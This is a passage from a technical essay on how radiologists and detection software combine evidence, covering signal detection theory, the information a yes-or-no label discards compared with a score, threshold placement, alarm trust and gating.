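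Suppose the software has a d' of 2 and the radiologist a d' of 1, 500 of 1,000 films show a collapsed lung, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Alone, the software is right on 841 films. The radiologist should overturn a flag only if their own evidence favours a healthy lung by more than 5.3 to 1, and overturning a "no flag" takes equally strong evidence the other way. The radiologist has evidence that strong against the software's answer on 12% of the films it got wrong and 1.5% of those it got right. They therefore correct 19 of the software's 159 errors and wrongly overturn 13 of its 841 correct answers. By reading all 1,000 films, the radiologist raises the number of correct answers to 848, a gain of 7 (counts are rounded).

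With the score, the same radiologist could bring the total to 868, because they could tell which films scored close to the threshold and which had extreme scores. They can't tell this from the label alone. On films close to the threshold, the score is only weak evidence either way, so a moderate impression from the radiologist is enough to decide the answer. On films with extreme scores, the radiologist can keep the software's answer.

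If we exchange the two d' values, the radiologist alone is right on 841 films, the label raises this to 860, and the score would again raise it to 868. Here the label gives most of the improvement that the score would, because the radiologist can tell which films are close calls and follow the label on those.

The asymmetry grows with the gap in ability. If the software has a d' of 3 and the radiologist a d' of 1, the best use of the label yields about 3 more correct decisions per 10,000 films than the software makes alone, and the best use of the score yields about 99 more. For practical purposes, a radiologist who sees only the label might as well approve every one. A hospital that buys a program much better than its readers and shows them only "flag" or "no flag" leaves them almost nothing to contribute to detection, however conscientious they are. They may still notice problems the label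 doesn't address, such as a broken rib or a film filed under the wrong patient.

Douer and Meyer (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which measures how much of the outcome a human determines in a system such as an autonomous weapon. The weapon classifies an object as a target or not, and the human decides whether to engage it. The human in their model uses two criteria, has information uncorrelated with the machine's, knows how good the machine is, and has the final say. They measure the human's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the machine's classification is known. It is 0 if the classification settles the decision and 1 if the two are independent. They found that this share is often low even when the human has major functions.

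With balanced stakes, their formula gives 0.85 when the radiologist has a d' of 2 and the software has a d' of 1. It gives 0.69 when both have a d' of 1, and 0.20 when the radiologist has a d' of 1 and the software has a d' of 2. In the last case the radiologist makes every final decision, yet about 97% of those decisions match the software's label. The formula measures the radiologist's influence, whether good or bad, so a radiologist who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every film would score 1, the maximum.

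That radiologist can increase their influence only by overturning more labels than the evidence justifies, which makes the pair less accurate. People are evidently tempted to do this, since the participants in *Leaving money on the table* (2025) fell furthest short of the optimal strategy when their aid was most reliable. A hospital that wants both more influence for its radiologists and better detection has to give them more than the label, so that they can tell which of the software's answers are worth questioning.

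## How much information a threshold destroys

The losses calculated so far assume bell curves of equal width, and most also assume that the radiologist and the software do not share errors. Even without these assumptions, an ideal user can never do better with a label than with the score it was made from.

### Why a label cannot beat its score

The software computes the label from the score, so a radiologist who sees the score and knows the threshold can work out the label and make the same decision as with the label alone. If the score supports a better decision, they can make that one instead. This holds however rare the condition is and however harmful false positives and false negatives are. It also holds when a skin fold misleads both the radiologist and the software, because their errors don't need to be independent.

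Processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries about the thing it is evidence for, a principle called the *data-processing inequality*. A related idea, *Blackwell's ordering*, ranks one source of evidence above another if an ideal decision-maker can do at least as well with it in every decision problem, whatever the prior probabilities and the consequences of each choice. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when someone could produce the second source by processing the first, with or without added random noise.

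When there are only two kinds of case, the ROC curves show the ordering. One source ranks above another if its curve is never lower. The label's curve is two straight lines joining the label's point to opposite corners of the plot. The score's curve meets those lines at that point and at the corners, and is higher everywhere else.

A label is therefore as useful as the score to a user whose best cut-off is the one used to make the label. When half the films show a collapsed lung and both kinds of error are equally bad, a clerk with no evidence of their own sorts 84% of films correctly with either the score or the midpoint label. But a radiologist's own evidence changes the cut-off they need from film to film.

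Blackwell's ordering does not rank every pair of sources. Two labels made by applying different thresholds to the same score have ROC lines that cross, so each is better for some users. The ordering also assumes ideal users, and people who misread or ignore a score can do worse with more information.

### The best one-bit summary

Software that can send only one of two messages could in principle divide the scores between them in any way. For example, it could flag only films with scores between 1 and 2. Engineers faced the same problem with networks of sensors that send short messages to a centre. In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis reviews the theory for a "fusion center" that makes the final decision from the messages and, in the general model, an observation of its own. When there is only one sensor, it corresponds to the software, and the fusion center corresponds to a radiologist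 who sees the film and the software's label.

If the observations are independent once the true state is fixed, each sensor can do no better than compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold. The proof holds everyone else's rule fixed and asks which message is cheaper. Take the earlier example with balanced stakes and a d' of 1 on each side. After a flag, the radiologist says yes to 62.1% of the healthy films and misses 9.6% of the collapsed lungs, and after no flag the two figures change places. For a film whose score has a likelihood ratio of L, the expected loss is then proportional to

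if the software flags the film: 0.621 + 0.096L

if it does not: 0.096 + 0.621L

Each is a straight line in L, and two different straight lines cross at most once. These cross at L = 1, so the software should flag every film above that ratio and no film below it. Different costs, priors or criteria would move the crossing point, but the rule would still be a single cutoff. With more than two messages there are more lines, and the best rule divides the likelihood ratio into consecutive intervals. For example, "no alarm", "warning" and "alarm" should be three consecutive ranges of L.

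Tsitsiklis credits the result to Tenney and Sandell, who first studied the problem in 1981. They considered two sensors, two hypotheses and two messages, with a cost that depended only on the sensors' own decisions, but their proof contained the essential ideas. *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers* (Tsitsiklis, 1989) extended the result to a much broader class of problems, including maximising most of the usual information measures.

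A single cut on the likelihood ratio can correspond to more than one cut on the score. Nguyen and Nguyen, in *On Binary Quantizer For Maximizing Mutual Information*, show that one threshold on the measurement is enough when the likelihood ratio steadily rises or falls with it, and that several may be necessary otherwise. Suppose noise films have scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while films with a collapsed lung have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Very low scores, like high ones, are then more common among films with a collapsed lung. A cut at a likelihood ratio of 1 flags scores above 1.18 and scores below −1.85. A maker who flags only the high scores loses more information than a yes-or-no label has to lose.

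The theorem assumes independence. Without it, Tsitsiklis reports, the problem becomes intractable in general, and thresholding the likelihood ratio may no longer be best. The assumption is doubtful for chest X-rays, where human and machine look at the same film. Binarising doesn't save much computation, since a sensor has to calculate its likelihood ratio before it can apply the threshold. It does reduce communication, which mattered for remote sensors in the 1980s but hardly matters for a number on a radiologist's screen.

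### Measuring the loss

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence a source provides. It is the average log likelihood ratio in signal cases, expressed in nats when the logarithms are natural. The log likelihood ratio of a score y is My − M²/2, where M is the software's d'. In signal films y averages M, so the score's divergence is M²/2, or 0.50 nats when d' is 1.

A label has only two possible log likelihood ratios. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, their average in signal films is

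divergence of the label = h ln(h/f) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − f))

With a d' of 1 and the threshold midway between the two means, the hit rate h is 0.691 and the false-alarm rate f is 0.309. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.807 for a "yes" and −0.807 for a "no", so the label's divergence is 0.31 nats, or 62% of the score's 0.5 nats.

If a decision-maker collects many independent readings and holds the miss rate fixed, the best possible false-alarm rate falls by a factor of roughly e for every nat of evidence the readings provide. A score provides 0.50 nats and a label 0.31, so 100 scores provide about as much evidence as 162 labels.

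Divergence also adds across independent sources, because their likelihood ratios multiply. A radiologist with a d' of 1 adds 0.50 nats, which brings the pair's total to 1.00 nat with the detector's score and 0.81 with only its label. The pair bases its final yes or no on this evidence alone, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence calculated from its hit and false-alarm rates with the formula above cannot exceed that total. If the pair's miss and false-alarm rates are equal, at most 82% of its decisions can be correct with the score and 80% with the label.

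The true optima are 76% and 74%, so the limit is valid but loose. The final decision is also a yes or no, so it discards evidence too. The limit is general because it requires only the divergence of the radiologist's evidence, which need not follow a bell curve. However, it does not give a limit on d', because a score with 0.81 nats would have a d' of √(2 × 0.81), or 1.27, and the best pair with a label reaches 1.30.

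As the software improves, the midpoint label keeps a smaller share of the score's divergence. At a d' of 3, the score provides 4.50 nats and the label 2.28, about half. In films with a collapsed lung, the score's average log likelihood ratio of 4.50 corresponds to odds of 90 to 1, but a flag never provides more than 14 to 1.

Other measures give different answers. *Mutual information*, which Douer and Meyer used to build their responsibility measure, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the true state. If half the films show a collapsed lung, the initial uncertainty is one bit. At a d' of 1, the score removes 0.161 bits and the midpoint label removes 0.109, or about 68% as much. At a d' of 3, the score removes 0.760 bits and the label 0.646, or about 85% as much.

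| Share of the score's value that a midpoint label keeps | d' near 0 | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 64% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mutual information, half of cases signals | 64% | 68% | 76% | 85% |
| Accuracy above chance of the software alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shares differ because the measures weight strong evidence differently. Divergence grows with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and has no upper limit, so going from 14 to 1 to 90 to 1 adds a lot to it. The same change adds little to mutual information, because little uncertainty is left at 14 to 1. With balanced stakes, the accuracy of the software alone depends only on whether the ratio exceeds 1, which is what the label records.

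Kullback–Leibler divergence can give two answers because it depends on direction. One can average the log likelihood ratio in favour of signal over the signal cases, or the log likelihood ratio in favour of noise over the noise cases. The two averages are equal for two bell curves of equal width, and they stay equal for a yes-or-no label if the threshold is midway between the curves. But if software with a d' of 3 has its threshold at 2.5 instead of 1.5, the label keeps 64% of the divergence averaged over signal cases and only 25% of the divergence averaged over noise cases. A flag is then very strong evidence of a collapsed lung, with a likelihood ratio of 111 to 1, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence of a healthy one.

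The percentage of information that binarising destroys therefore depends on the measure, and a figure given without its measure is incomplete. None of these percentages measures how much of the team's gain survives. When the software has a d' of 2 and the radiologist a d' of 1, the label keeps 57% of the software's divergence and 76% of its mutual information, but less than a quarter of the improvement the team would make over the software alone if it had the score.

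### Weak signals and the figure of 64%

In the first column of the table, divergence and mutual information both give 64%, a figure that is simple to derive. Let the software's d' be a small number M, and let t be the threshold, measured from the noise average. Let φ(t) be the height of the standard bell curve at t and, as before, let Φ(t) be the share of the curve below t.

Treat the label as a number that is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. In noise films its average is the false-alarm rate, 1 − Φ(t). Moving the curve to the right by a small distance M pushes an extra area of about Mφ(t) past the threshold, so in signal films the average is higher by Mφ(t). The variance of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 0, here Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)). The squared distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is therefore

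M² × φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))]

The squared distance for the score is M², so the label keeps a share φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))] of the machine's squared d'. For a weak signal, a threshold at the midpoint is close to t = 0, where the share is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%.

| Threshold t | Share of films flagged | Share of squared d' kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 58% |
| 1 | 16% | 44% |
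| 2 | 2% | 13% |

A weak detector with a strict threshold therefore provides very little information. It rarely flags anything, so the absence of a flag is almost uninformative, and the few flags it does raise cannot make up for that.

The design of detectors leads to the same limit. *Pitman efficiency* compares how many observations two statistical tests need as the effect they look for becomes very small. *Applications of Ali-Silvey Distance Measures in the Design of Generalized Quantizers* starts from a large family of divergences, including Kullback–Leibler, and finds that the conditions for detecting small signals match those from Pitman efficiency.

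The same figure appears in psychology, where researchers often split a continuous variable, such as a test score, into "high" and "low" before relating it to something else. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated how this weakens the correlation between two normally distributed variables. Splitting one at the mean multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or 0.798, a factor Cohen took from a 1940 textbook by Peters and Van Voorhis. The split variable therefore accounts for only 0.637 times as much variance as the original (misprinted in the abstract as 0.647). Under representative conditions, the loss of statistical power is equivalent to discarding 38% of the cases, and it grows as the split moves away from the mean.

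Binarising a weak detector is thus much like throwing away a bit more than a third of its data. Adding what is left to the radiologist's own evidence gives a rough formula for the pair:

combined d' ≈ √(H² + 0.64M²)

For a radiologist with a d' of 1, this formula gives 1.01 when the software's d' is 0.2 and 1.08 when it is 0.5, both equal to the exact values to two decimals. Unlike Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, it never falls below the radiologist's own d' when the aid is weak. When both have a d' of 1, it is slightly low, at 1.28 instead of 1.30. It fails when the software's d' is 2, because it gives 1.88 for a pair that could reach 2 by copying the label. The 64% figure therefore applies only to weak detectors.

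### What a third, fourth and fifth level recover

The same calculation works for graded outputs. Each level contributes the square of the difference between the curve's heights at its two ends, divided by the share of films at that level. The sum is the share of squared d' kept. If the signal is weak and the scores have a variance of 1, the sum also equals one minus the variance of the scores within the levels. The best graded output therefore makes the scores within each level as similar as possible.

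Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while retaining as much information as possible, and made numerical recommendations for normally distributed data. In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) addressed the equivalent engineering problem of converting an analogue signal to a fixed number of digital levels with the smallest average squared error. At the optimum, each cut-off lies halfway between neighbouring output values, and each output value is the average of the inputs it replaces. Max's computer procedure guessed the first output value, calculated the rest from these two conditions, and tried a new guess if the last value did not satisfy them.

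Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's loss is proportional to the within-group variance that Max minimised. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, traced related work on estimating averages from ordered data, classification and tests for trend. So researchers in several fields reached the same numbers, apparently without much contact.

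Max's errors for two, three, four and five levels are 0.363, 0.190, 0.118 and 0.080 of the original variance. The middle column below gives the fraction of the variance that remains. The last column applies the same cut-offs, centred on the midpoint, to a radiologist and software that each have a d' of 1, with balanced stakes.

| Levels shown | Share of squared d' kept, weak signal | Best combined d', both with a d' of 1 |
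|---|---|---|
| 2 (label) | 64% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 81% | 1.36 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.38 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.39 |
| Full score | 100% | 1.41 |

The third level recovers almost half of what the label lost, and the fifth adds only 4 percentage points. A designer who worries that a score with two decimals would distract or mislead people can show five levels and, in theory, lose very little information. The exact positions of the cut-offs matter little if they are sensibly spread. Max calculated the best equally spaced levels, and with five of them the error is 0.082 instead of 0.080.

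A third level adds little information if it is badly placed. The best two cut-offs for a weak signal are 0.61 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, so each outer level contains 27% of cases. If a designer instead keeps the label's cut-off at the midpoint and adds an "urgent alarm" for the top 2% of scores, the output keeps 70% of the score's information, compared with 64% for the yes-or-no label.

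Adding a third level helps most in cases where the yes-or-no label added little. In the earlier example of software with a d' of 2 and a radiologist with a d' of 1, the label raised the number of correct answers in 1,000 films only from 841 to 848, while the score could raise it to 868. Suppose the software instead shows "unsure" for scores within 0.4 of the midpoint, which covers 19% of films, and "flag" or "no flag" for the rest. The pair can then reach 861, which captures about three quarters of the gain available from the score. An "unsure" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the radiologist decides those films on their own evidence alone, and nearly always follows the software on the others.

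The band of 0.4 is narrower than Max's 0.61. For a strong detector, an extra level is most useful near the threshold, where a radiologist's evidence can still change the answer. Finer distinctions among films whose classification is already almost certain add little.

These shares all depend on the bell curve. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018) studies what share of the available mutual information a limited number of levels keeps, for arbitrary distributions. With two kinds of case, no fixed number of levels guarantees a fixed share. For the worst distributions, the number of levels needed to keep a given share grows with the logarithm of one over the available information. These distributions mix many strengths of evidence, with strong evidence so rare that each strength contributes a similar amount to the total. The output of a detector that is usually uninformative but occasionally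 nearly certain somewhat resembles these distributions, and its yes-or-no label would keep less than 64% of the information.

### A proposed bound that fails

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim tight bounds on what a human and an AI can achieve together. The bounds are supposed to cover any rule that combines the two partners' yes-or-no answers and confidence ratings. In their model, each partner's confidence rises steadily with that partner's evidence, so the rule has access to everything a radiologist would know if the score were displayed. If the bounds were right, they would replace much of the arithmetic above.

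For partners with independent errors, their formula for the optimal accuracy is

best team accuracy = a + e × Φ(d/√2)

where a is the accuracy of the better partner, e is that partner's error rate, and d is the smaller of the two sensitivities. Two partners who toss coins have an accuracy of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, although no rule can get more than 50% out of two coins.

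For two partners with a d' of 1, each right 69% of the time, the formula gives a team accuracy of 93%, but the exact optimum is 76%. Even an oracle that chose the correct answer whenever the partners disagreed would be right on only 90.5% of cases, because both partners are wrong on the other 9.5%. Yet Guo and colleagues say that a rule that selects one of the two answers attains their optimum. The mistake may come from treating Φ(d/√2), which is the exact team accuracy for two equally good, independent partners, as the share of the better partner's errors that the team corrects.

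Their other bounds have similar problems. The upper bound on the team's gain is proportional to the square root of the difference in sensitivity, so it is zero for two equally good partners, even though they can raise their accuracy from 69% to 76% by working together. For partners with a d' of 1 and 3, the lower bound is a gain of 25 percentage points, which is impossible because the better partner is wrong on only 7% of cases.

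Guo and colleagues also state that no rule can improve on the better partner once the correlation between the two partners' errors exceeds a threshold, about 0.5 when both are near chance. The ceiling for correlated evidence gives a counterexample. If two equally weak partners have normally distributed evidence with a correlation of 0.9, their errors correlate at about 0.71, but their best combined d' is still 2.6% higher than either one's alone.

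The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy in data on people and AI models classifying images. This correlation can be high even if the formula is wrong, because better partners generally make better teams. The reported average error of 2.1 percentage points is harder to reconcile with the printed formula. The proofs are sketches that refer to an extended version, which may contain different expressions. The published formula cannot be used as a bound to judge real teams.

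## Where the threshold should be set

The maker of the chest X-ray software has to choose its threshold before any radiologist sees a flag. Sorkin and Woods's analysis showed that an alarm and its operator do not perform best together when the threshold is set to minimize the errors the alarm makes alone. They described setting it this way as the usual practice, and it would be an obvious choice for the X-ray software too.

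### Solving for three cut-offs at once

The radiologist's two criteria depend on the software's hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, which depend on the threshold. The best threshold depends in turn on what the radiologist does with a flag. A designer therefore has to find all three cut-offs together:

1. Fix a threshold and calculate h and f.
2. Find the radiologist's best criteria for those rates, one after a flag and one after no flag.
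3. Work out the pair's hit and false-alarm rates, and from them the expected loss per film: (share of signal cases × cost of a miss × pair's miss rate) + (share of noise cases × cost of a false alarm × pair's false-alarm rate).
4. Move the threshold and repeat until the expected loss is as low as possible.

Meyer and Kuchar searched for the threshold that gave the highest combined d'. When signals are rare or one error is worse than the other, it is better to minimize expected loss, because d' doesn't account for how often signals occur or how bad each error is.

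In the running example, the radiologist and the software each have a d' of 2, one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, and both errors are equally bad. The radiologist alone makes 70 errors in 1,000 films, and with the score on display would make 39. With a label, the number depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Films flagged, of 1,000 | Errors by the software alone | Errors by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
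| 0 | 548 | 452 | 59.5 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 227 | 159 | 48.5 |
| 1.45 | 137 | 95 | 46.7 |
| 2.1 | 62 | 70 | 50.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 85 | 62.1 |

The software alone does best at a threshold of 2.1, but the software and radiologist together do best at about 1.45, where the software flags more than twice as many films. At 1.45 the software flags 66 healthy films, and the radiologist dismisses 55 of them. At 2.1 it misses 54 collapsed lungs, and the radiologist finds only 19 of those. Because the radiologist corrects a larger share of the false flags than of the misses, the threshold should be lower than it would be for the software alone. The exact setting matters little, since any threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 adds at most about 0.2 errors per 1,000 films.

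A film exactly at the best threshold should have the same expected loss whether the software flags it or not. Write H₁ and F₁ for the radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates after a flag, and H₀ and F₀ for the rates after no flag. The likelihood ratio at the threshold should then be

β × (F₁ − F₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

β is the ratio a detector working alone would need, which is 9 in this example. The fraction divides the extra false alarms a flag causes by the extra detections it causes. At the pair's best threshold it is 0.163/0.600, which lowers the required ratio from 9 to about 2.5.

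The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the radiologist ignores the label, both differences are zero and every threshold works equally well. A designer who adjusts the software to the radiologist's current habits could therefore stop at a useless setting. Searching the whole range of thresholds avoids this.

### Weak detectors and off-centre thresholds

The gap between the two thresholds is much larger for a weak detector. Suppose the software's d' is only 0.5. Working alone, it would make the fewest errors with a threshold of about 4.6, where it would flag roughly three films in a million. Collapsed lungs are rare and its evidence is weak, so it can hardly do better than flagging nothing. That label is worthless to a radiologist. The best threshold for the pair is about 0.4, where the software flags 36% of films and the pair makes 68.5 errors, compared with 70.1 for the radiologist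 alone. If the radiologist saw the score instead of the label, the pair would make 67.6.

The retained-information formula from the previous section explains why. A weak detector's label keeps 64% of its squared d' when the threshold is at the midpoint, 44% when it is one standard deviation away, and 13% when it is two away. These shares don't depend on how rare the condition is or how serious the errors are. The radiologist accounts for both when setting the two criteria, so a weak detector contributes most if its label splits the films fairly evenly.

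The threshold should be away from the midpoint when the software supplies much of the evidence and either signals are rare or one kind of error is more serious than the other. Suppose the software has a d' of 2 and one film in ten shows a collapsed lung. The best threshold is then 1.45 if the radiologist's d' is also 2, about 1.9 if it is 1, and 2.1, the software's own optimum, if the radiologist has no evidence. If signals are common and misses are the more serious error, the threshold should be below the midpoint. If the rarity of signals and the seriousness of misses cancel out, as they do here when a miss is nine times as serious as a false alarm, the midpoint is best both for the software alone and for the pair.

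### What alarms cost the operator

These calculations assume that the radiologist's d' stays at 2 no matter how many flags appear. Sorkin and Woods considered operators in factories, cockpits and control rooms, who have other work to do and may analyse the data only when an alarm sounds. They concluded that such a system may be limited to a narrow range of hit and false-alarm rates, and that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

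In the running example, a small loss of attention is enough to change which threshold is better. If dealing with 137 flags instead of 62 lowers the radiologist's d' from 2 to 1.8, the pair makes 51.8 errors at a threshold of 1.45, compared with 50.6 at 2.1.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a human and an alarm together may outperform the human alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is relatively low. An ideal user with unlimited attention cannot do worse with a label than without one, and in the table the pair beats the radiologist even at a threshold of 0. Any such restriction must therefore come from limits on the operator, such as divided attention or habitually examining only the cases that set off the alarm.

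In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, student pilots did better with a lenient alarm than with a balanced one. They kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots used the balanced alarm, which made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. The other 12 used the lenient alarm, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (d') was 1.89 with the balanced alarm and 3.38 with the lenient one, and their tracking error was about 11% lower with the lenient one.

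The threshold alone cannot explain so large a difference. Both alarms had a d' of about 1.3 to 1.5. Assuming independent errors, even a pilot who saw the better alarm's full score would have needed an unaided d' of 3.0 to reach 3.38, so the second group must have had much better evidence of its own. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, though they admit that this leaves part of the improvement unexplained. They also warn against extending the result to very rare events. In their experiment, about half of the aircraft were on a collision course, and about 70% of the lenient alarms were true.

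Elvers and ElRif varied both the alarm's and the person's cut-offs in their experiment. They found that the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the person and the alarm relied on overlapping information.

### Predictive value when signals are rare

A detector's *positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its *negative predictive value* is the share of cases without an alarm that contain no signal. Both depend on how common signals are as well as on the detector. The software flags 84% of films that show a collapsed lung and 16% of healthy films. If 1% of 10,000 films show a collapsed lung, it flags 84 of those 100 films and about 1,570 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only about 5% of its flags are correct, while 99.8% of the unflagged films are healthy. If half of the films showed a collapsed lung, 84% of its flags would be correct.

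A flag is informative even when its predictive value is only 5%. It multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 5.3, as it would in any other group of films, and here that raises them from 1:99 to about 1:19. A stricter threshold makes flags more trustworthy but causes the software to miss more collapsed lungs. For half of the flags to be true at 1% prevalence, the threshold would have to be 2.9, and the software would then miss 82% of the collapsed lungs.

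Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that warnings often have low predictive value even when a very sensitive detector has a very strict threshold. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars, where impending collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would be true.

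Bustamante and Bliss (2005) built such an alarm for an experiment in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students performed simulated flight tasks for half an hour while an alarm checked two engines every second. A problem arose in 1% of those seconds, and the alarm had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of about 5% (a d' of 3.98). It produced 18 true alarms and 82 false ones. The participants checked 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, as one would expect when the two look and sound the same.

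Participants would have scored the most points on the engine task, on average, by checking every alarm. Checking an alarm and then responding correctly earned 3 points if the alarm was true and 0 if it was false, an average of 0.54. Ignoring an alarm lost 3 points if it was true and earned 1 if it was false, an average of 0.28. But each check also took time from the flight tasks, so skipping some checks may have been sensible.

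### Cry wolf, compliance and reliance

People who experience many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, a pattern known as the *cry wolf* effect. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and clearly more slowly when 25% were.

Ignoring alarms can be a correct response when few of them are true. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students inspect containers in a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. These rates were the same for every group, but the share of faulty containers ranged from about 5% to about 82%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Participants knew these percentages and had no other evidence about the containers. By the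 end, they acted on about 16% of alarms in the 10% group and on almost all of them in the 70% and 90% groups.

Of the 35 people in the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Right and wrong decisions had equal and opposite payoffs, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when fewer than half were true. Another 16 acted on some alarms and ignored others, although they had no information about which were true. The remaining three acted on nearly every alarm.

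In a second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data before responding, and far fewer alarms went unanswered. Making the checks more laborious in a third experiment did not bring back the cry wolf effect, but adding another task in a fourth did affect it. A radiologist who can look at the film is like these participants. A low predictive value should make the radiologist demand more evidence before saying yes but still look at the film, though a heavy workload may lead them to skip it.

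Trust in an alarm includes both *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, refraining from action while it is silent. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. For an ideal user, compliance depends only on the alarm's positive predictive value and reliance only on its negative predictive value. A lenient threshold should therefore reduce compliance and increase reliance, and a strict one should do the reverse.

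In practice, users' compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. They measured compliance as how far the criterion fell after a red cue, and reliance as how far it rose after a green one, compared with blocks without cues. Compliance was the same whether green cues were correct 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended on the accuracy of the red cues. When only 75% of red cues were correct, participants showed no reliance on green cues, even though those were correct 90% of the time. An ideal user with a d' of 1.2, roughly what these participants achieved unaided, would have raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations after a green cue.

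This asymmetry weakens the case for lenient thresholds. If a designer accepts more false alarms so that users can trust the detector's silence, users may stop trusting the silence as well as the alarms. In the simulated cockpit, however, the lenient alarm seems to have increased reliance. Most of its alarms were true, and the effect may be different where most are false.

### When prevalence or costs change

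A threshold that is best for one prevalence and one set of costs is usually wrong for another. Suppose the maker sets the threshold at 1.45 for hospitals where one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, and a trauma unit where half of them do buys the software. With the radiologist's and the software's d' both still at 2, the pair could make the following numbers of correct decisions in 1,000 films:

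| What the pair adjusts to the new prevalence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 830 |
| The radiologist's criteria | 898 |
| The radiologist's criteria and the threshold | 903 |
| The cut-off on the combined evidence, with the score shown | 921 |

The radiologist can make up for most of the misplaced threshold if they know that the prevalence has changed, but someone with no evidence of their own cannot. If the maker had set the threshold at 2.1, the best value for the software alone at the original hospitals, a clerk who followed the label would get 721 decisions right in the trauma unit. With the score, the clerk could move the threshold to 1 and get 841 right. How much each kind of error matters can also change, even from one patient to the next, and a score lets the user move the threshold each time.

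A score displayed as a probability also assumes a prevalence, but the user can adjust it for a different one. If one film in ten at a hospital shows a collapsed lung, a film scored at 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9. At a hospital where only one film in a hundred does, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. With a label, the user can recalculate the predictive value of a flag but cannot tell which flagged films would fall below a stricter threshold. Adjusting for prevalence this way assumes that collapsed lungs look alike at both hospitals. If one has more severe cases, the score's distribution also changes, and the likelihood ratios need new estimates.

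A maker can also let users move the threshold, and *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* notes that alarms often allow this. Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that such control helps only if users have the information and ability to choose a good setting. Users gain that information slowly from experience when signals are rare. At 1% prevalence, a hospital would have to follow up about 10,000 films to find 100 cases of collapsed lung, and its estimate of an 84% hit rate would still be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

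## When a rule acts on the label or score

So far, a radiologist has read every film and decided how much weight to give the software's output. A hospital can instead apply a fixed rule to that output. The rule might determine which films a radiologist reads, or combine the output with the radiologist's judgment after each film has been assessed separately by both.

### Gating

The simplest procedure is *gating*. Only flagged films go to a radiologist, and the hospital treats the rest as healthy. The team says yes only if the software and the radiologist both do, so

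team's hit rate = h × (radiologist's hit rate on flagged films)

The second factor is at most 1, so the team's hit rate cannot exceed h, the software's hit rate. Suppose the software has a d' of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its threshold is then 1.645, and its hit rate is Φ(2 − 1.645), or 64%. Of every 100 collapsed lungs, 36 never reach a radiologist, so even a team with a perfect radiologist, who would remove all the false alarms, would find only 64.

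Raising this ceiling means the radiologist has to read many more films. For a ceiling of 95%, the software has to flag 36% of healthy films, and for 99% it has to flag 63%. If one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, the radiologist reads 420 of every 1,000 films at the 95% ceiling and 664 at the 99% ceiling.

Gating can still be worthwhile. In the running example, the radiologist also has a d' of 2 and both errors are equally bad. With the 5% false-alarm rate, the radiologist reads 109 films in 1,000, and the team makes 53 errors. If the radiologist also read the other 891 films, using the stricter criterion that suits unflagged films, they would find 10 more collapsed lungs and raise 4 more false alarms. The gate therefore reduces the reading by 89% and adds 6 errors. But if a miss is nine times as serious as a false alarm, the radiologist would find 25 more collapsed lungs by reading the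 unflagged films, and the gate becomes hard to defend.

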